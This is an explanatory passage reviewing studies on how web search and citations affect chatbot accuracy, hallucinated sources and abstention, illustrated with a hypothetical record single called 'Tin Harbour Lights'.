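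Most chatbots now come with a search tool, and the model often decides when to use it. That decision depends on the model detecting a gap in its knowledge. In a side experiment with short questions, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to abstain when a work of art was invented but to answer wrongly when it was real and little known, such as a piece by a minor artist in a local gallery. A model might therefore skip the search for "Tin Harbour Lights" because the name seems just familiar enough.

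When models search, they do very well on the established short-answer tests. Fan and colleagues cite SimpleQA scores of 90 per cent for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 scored about 49 per cent without a second answer to compare, although the settings differed. About 3 per cent of SimpleQA's questions have errors, so 95 per cent is close to the highest score a model could reasonably get. All the questions and answers are public, so a search might find them.

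Google's FACTS benchmark has separate tests for answering from memory and with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns suggest that search narrows the gap between models. Claude was 46 points behind Gemini when answering from memory and 11 points behind with search. The columns come from different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the gain from search.

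Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with and without search more directly in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reports in six languages and put them to six chatbots with search. The questions covered details such as names, dates, places and figures. In a follow-up test without search, accuracy was 51 to 61 per cent, compared with 89 to 97 per cent with search.

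The models can't have learned these news events in training, so their scores without search must come largely from background knowledge and from ruling out unlikely options. With five options, blind guessing would score 20 per cent. The multiple-choice format also raises the scores with search. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions both with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9 to about 71 per cent when the models had to supply the answer themselves, as they do when someone asks a chatbot about a record label.

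Search helps less when a question calls for a judgement about evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that all the tested models did poorly at fact-checking from memory, and that web search improved them inconsistently. Giving them evidence that someone had already selected could help. This fits the large gains on ArtistMus, where the answer was almost always in the Wikipedia pages the system searched.

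### Finding the right page is the hard part

Suzgun and colleagues sorted the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. The last column applies each cause to the single.

| Cause | Share of errors | What it would look like for the single |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant page, or too little on it | 38.8% | The search finds only tour dates |
| A relevant page with different details | 32.7% | The page gives the label of a later reissue |
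| Answer in the wrong format | 9.2% | The model finds Pellwick, but the test cannot read its reply |
| Page overridden | 8.2% | The page names Pellwick, but the model prefers Corran |
| Fact attached to the wrong entity | 4.5% | The model gives the label of another duo |
| Other misreadings | 6.6% | The model takes the date of a reissue for the original one |

More than 70 per cent of the errors occurred because the search did not find the right page. When the search found it, the models usually answered correctly. The 70 per cent figure is approximate because three language models classified the errors, and all three gave the same classification in only 54.5 per cent of cases.

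The second cause is the hardest for a reader to detect. In one example, a BBC Hindi article stated that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but a model found and answered from English sources that gave 10 to 12 per cent. Suzgun and colleagues do not count this as hallucination in the usual sense, since the model invented nothing. The answer was still wrong for the question, even though a link to one of the English sources would have supported it.

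Errors like this were most common in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3 per cent, against 89 to 91 per cent in the other five languages. For Hindi questions, chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet or other source. The researchers suspect that search engines index Hindi pages less well, though the Hindi questions also covered more local topics. Either explanation would also make answers about obscure records less reliable, because few pages mention them. The researchers add that the BBC is unusually easy to find online, so less prominent sources would probably give worse results.

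Accuracy also falls when the question itself contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed details in some questions so that they rested on a false premise, as when a user misremembers the year of a record. Models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on sound questions scored 19 to 70 per cent on these. The most easily misled model accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time. Detecting the false premise did not guarantee a correct answer. The model that detected the most false premises, 80 per cent, came second in accuracy, behind one that detected only 59 per cent but was better at finding the correct facts.

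### Do documents discourage abstention?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that giving a model documents could make it less willing to say that it does not know, although a search that finds nothing useful should make it more willing. The table shows how often three models from 2024 abstained.

| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
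| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this fall is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. To separate good answers from unjustified ones, the researchers counted a set of documents as sufficient if someone could draw a plausible answer to the question from it, even a false one. A fan page that wrongly names Corran is therefore sufficient, while a page about the duo's tours is not. Documents about two records called "Tin Harbour Lights" are also insufficient if nothing shows which one the user means.

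The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro classified the documents as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels were right for 93 per cent of a test sample. In one question set, which requires combining several facts, 55.4 per cent of the questions came with insufficient documents. Models often answered such questions wrongly instead of abstaining. They also made some errors when the documents were sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not solve the problem.

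A system that abstained whenever its documents were insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The leading models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions with insufficient documents correctly, mostly by using information learned in training, either alone or combined with a partial clue in the documents. Joren and colleagues therefore used both sufficiency and the model's own confidence to decide which answers to withhold. For the same share of questions answered, this gave more accurate answers than confidence alone in several tests, with gains ranging from zero to more than 10 percentage points.

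Newer models can have the same weakness. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, questions from FaithEval, a test in which the supplied text does not contain the answer. The model abstained on only 5.1 per cent of them. The experiment did not also test the model without documents, so it cannot show that the text made the model less cautious.

Their remedy tests whether an answer depends on the documents or on what the model associates with a name. It works as follows:

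1. The model answers the question from the documents.
2. A program replaces the names in both the question and the documents with invented ones of the same type, and the model answers again. The program does this three times with different names.
3. It translates the new answers back into the original names and counts how many match the first answer. If fewer than two of the three match, the system abstains.

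Suppose the retrieved page states that Pellwick issued the single, and the program changes "Pellwick" to "Nova". A model that relies on the page will answer "Nova", which translates back to "Pellwick" and matches the original answer. If the page names no label and the model said "Corran" because it associates that label with the Ostler Twins, replacing the duo's name should remove the association, so the new answers will probably not match the original.

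The table compares this with other methods for GPT-5.1. The second column comes from MIRAGE, a set of answerable questions, so a low figure there is better.

| Method | Abstained when the text lacked the answer | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 38.7% | 5.8% |
| Judging whether the documents are sufficient | 70.7% | 49.6% |
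| Replacing names | 70.1% | 0.5% |

Replacing names caught about as many unanswerable questions as the sufficiency test, and caused almost no mistaken abstentions on MIRAGE. It was less selective on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, where GPT-5.1 already abstained on about a third of the items without it. The method also needs at least three extra answers per question. It cannot detect errors in the source page, so a model that copies a false label from a fan page will pass.

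### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced two measures of how well citations support an answer:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Almost every statement about the world needs support under their rules, even an obvious one. Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about the single:

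| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The Ostler Twins released "Tin Harbour Lights" in 1983. | Discography, label history | Both give the year |
| Pellwick Records issued it. | Discography, tourist guide | Only the discography names the label |
| Pellwick pressed a few hundred copies and closed in 1985. | Label history | It gives the number of copies but not the closure |
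| Reviewers preferred the other side of the record. | None | |

The citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 60 per cent. The label history, cited for the third sentence, does not count because it supports only half of that sentence. If the chatbot had also cited a page that gave the year of closure, the two pages together would support the whole sentence and both would count. Recall would then be 75 per cent and precision 5/6, or 83 per cent.

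The two measures detect different problems. A chatbot that cited a supporting page and many irrelevant ones after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If it wrote four sentences and gave only one a citation, and that citation supported the sentence, its precision would be 100 per cent and its recall 25 per cent. Neither measures whether the sentences are true, because a sentence that repeats an error from its cited page counts as supported, while a true sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.

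Liu and colleagues had people apply these measures to answers from four early search chatbots, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, in February and March 2023. The 1,450 queries ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. These systems are long out of date, and many of the queries needed longer answers than a label's name.

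### Later audits

More recent audits are larger but often measure the answer as a whole, so their figures are not comparable with those from 2023. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Extending an earlier BBC study, they found similar problems in every language and with every assistant. They found problems in 45 per cent of answers, but this is not a rate of false citations, because they also assessed matters such as context and the separation of fact from opinion.

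Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI found that 90 per cent of the election answers failed, but that figure also counts bias and poor choice of sources. Full Fact found that chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

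Suzgun and colleagues counted links as well as correct answers:

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

GPT-5 gave links more often than Gemini 3 Pro but was wrong more than twice as often. Across the six chatbots, there was no clear relation between how often a chatbot gave links and how often it was wrong, though six is too few to rule one out. The comparison also doesn't show whether a particular chatbot's answers are more reliable when they include a link. All these models now have successors. Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked first, also wrote the questions.

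### HalluHard: citations over several turns

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard benchmark provides the most detailed recent evidence on whether citations support what a model writes. It has 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every question tells the model being tested to cite its sources.

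To grade answers in the first three subjects, an automatic judge picks out individual claims, finds the cited source and reads its full text where it can. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

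In programming, the judge checks for invented software packages and functions, and calculates the share of responses that contain at least one. The table shows hallucination rates with and without search for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
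| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced the average hallucination rate by about 16 points for GPT-5.2 and by half for Claude. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Claude slightly worse in programming, but these differences could be due to chance.

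A true statement counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to a source that doesn't contain it, so the rates do not mean that a third or more of the statements were false. The questions also call for detailed explanations of specialised material, which makes them much harder than a question about who issued a record.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure:

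| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Content not in the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the models mostly cited real sources, but those sources often lacked the details the models attributed to them. A reader who only checks that a link works would therefore miss most of the remaining failures.

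The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude may be due more to which sources they chose than to how carefully they read them. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and many of these are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the links, so it may have had only a title or summary to work from. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, which it could read in full.

Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In the subjects that required sources, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own earlier mistakes as material to work from. The rate fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower. Someone who doubts a cited answer may therefore do better to start a new conversation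 than to keep asking in the old one.

### What does a citation do by itself?

Asking a model for sources does not give it any new information. HalluHard tested models without search but still required them to cite sources. In about three or four of every ten claims about research, they cited a source that did not exist or described a real one wrongly. Smith and colleagues' models likewise supplied references on almost every topic, whether or not they could recall real ones.

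Asking for citations might still make a model more careful, for example by leading it to drop statements it has no source for. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without the request, using the same search results. Neither HalluHard nor Suzgun and colleagues' audit can show whether this happens, because both always included the request.

Readers may also trust an answer more because it has links, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the 2023 audit, the correlation between citation precision and how useful people found the answers was −0.96, so the answers that seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because some chatbots copied text from the pages they cited. Copying makes citations accurate, but the copied text often did not fit the question. The links themselves may not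 have affected the ratings, and a correlation that strong probably compares averages for only four chatbots.

In a statement quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI similarly described the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, as the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. This might be partly because longer, more detailed answers contain more claims that could be wrong. An experiment on trust would need to show people the same answer with no links, good links and irrelevant links.

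Citations are useful in practice because they make answers easier to check, though how much easier depends on the question. Two postgraduates took about ten hours to extract and check roughly 120 claims from HalluHard's research answers, because they first had to understand the papers. By contrast, looking for "Pellwick Records" on a discography page takes a few seconds.

A system could also check its own citations before it shows an answer, and remove any statement that the cited page does not support. HalluHard's judge gives an idea of how well this might work. It agreed with the two postgraduates' consensus on 97.0 per cent of decisions about whether a source was real and correctly described, and on 87.9 per cent of decisions about whether the source contained the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of decisions about whether the source contained the claim,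 so some of these cases were hard to decide. Such a check would catch a record label that the model supplied from memory and linked to a page of tour dates. The system would need a second, independent source to catch a fan page that wrongly credits the single to Corran, and there may not be one for a record that only a handful of pages mention.
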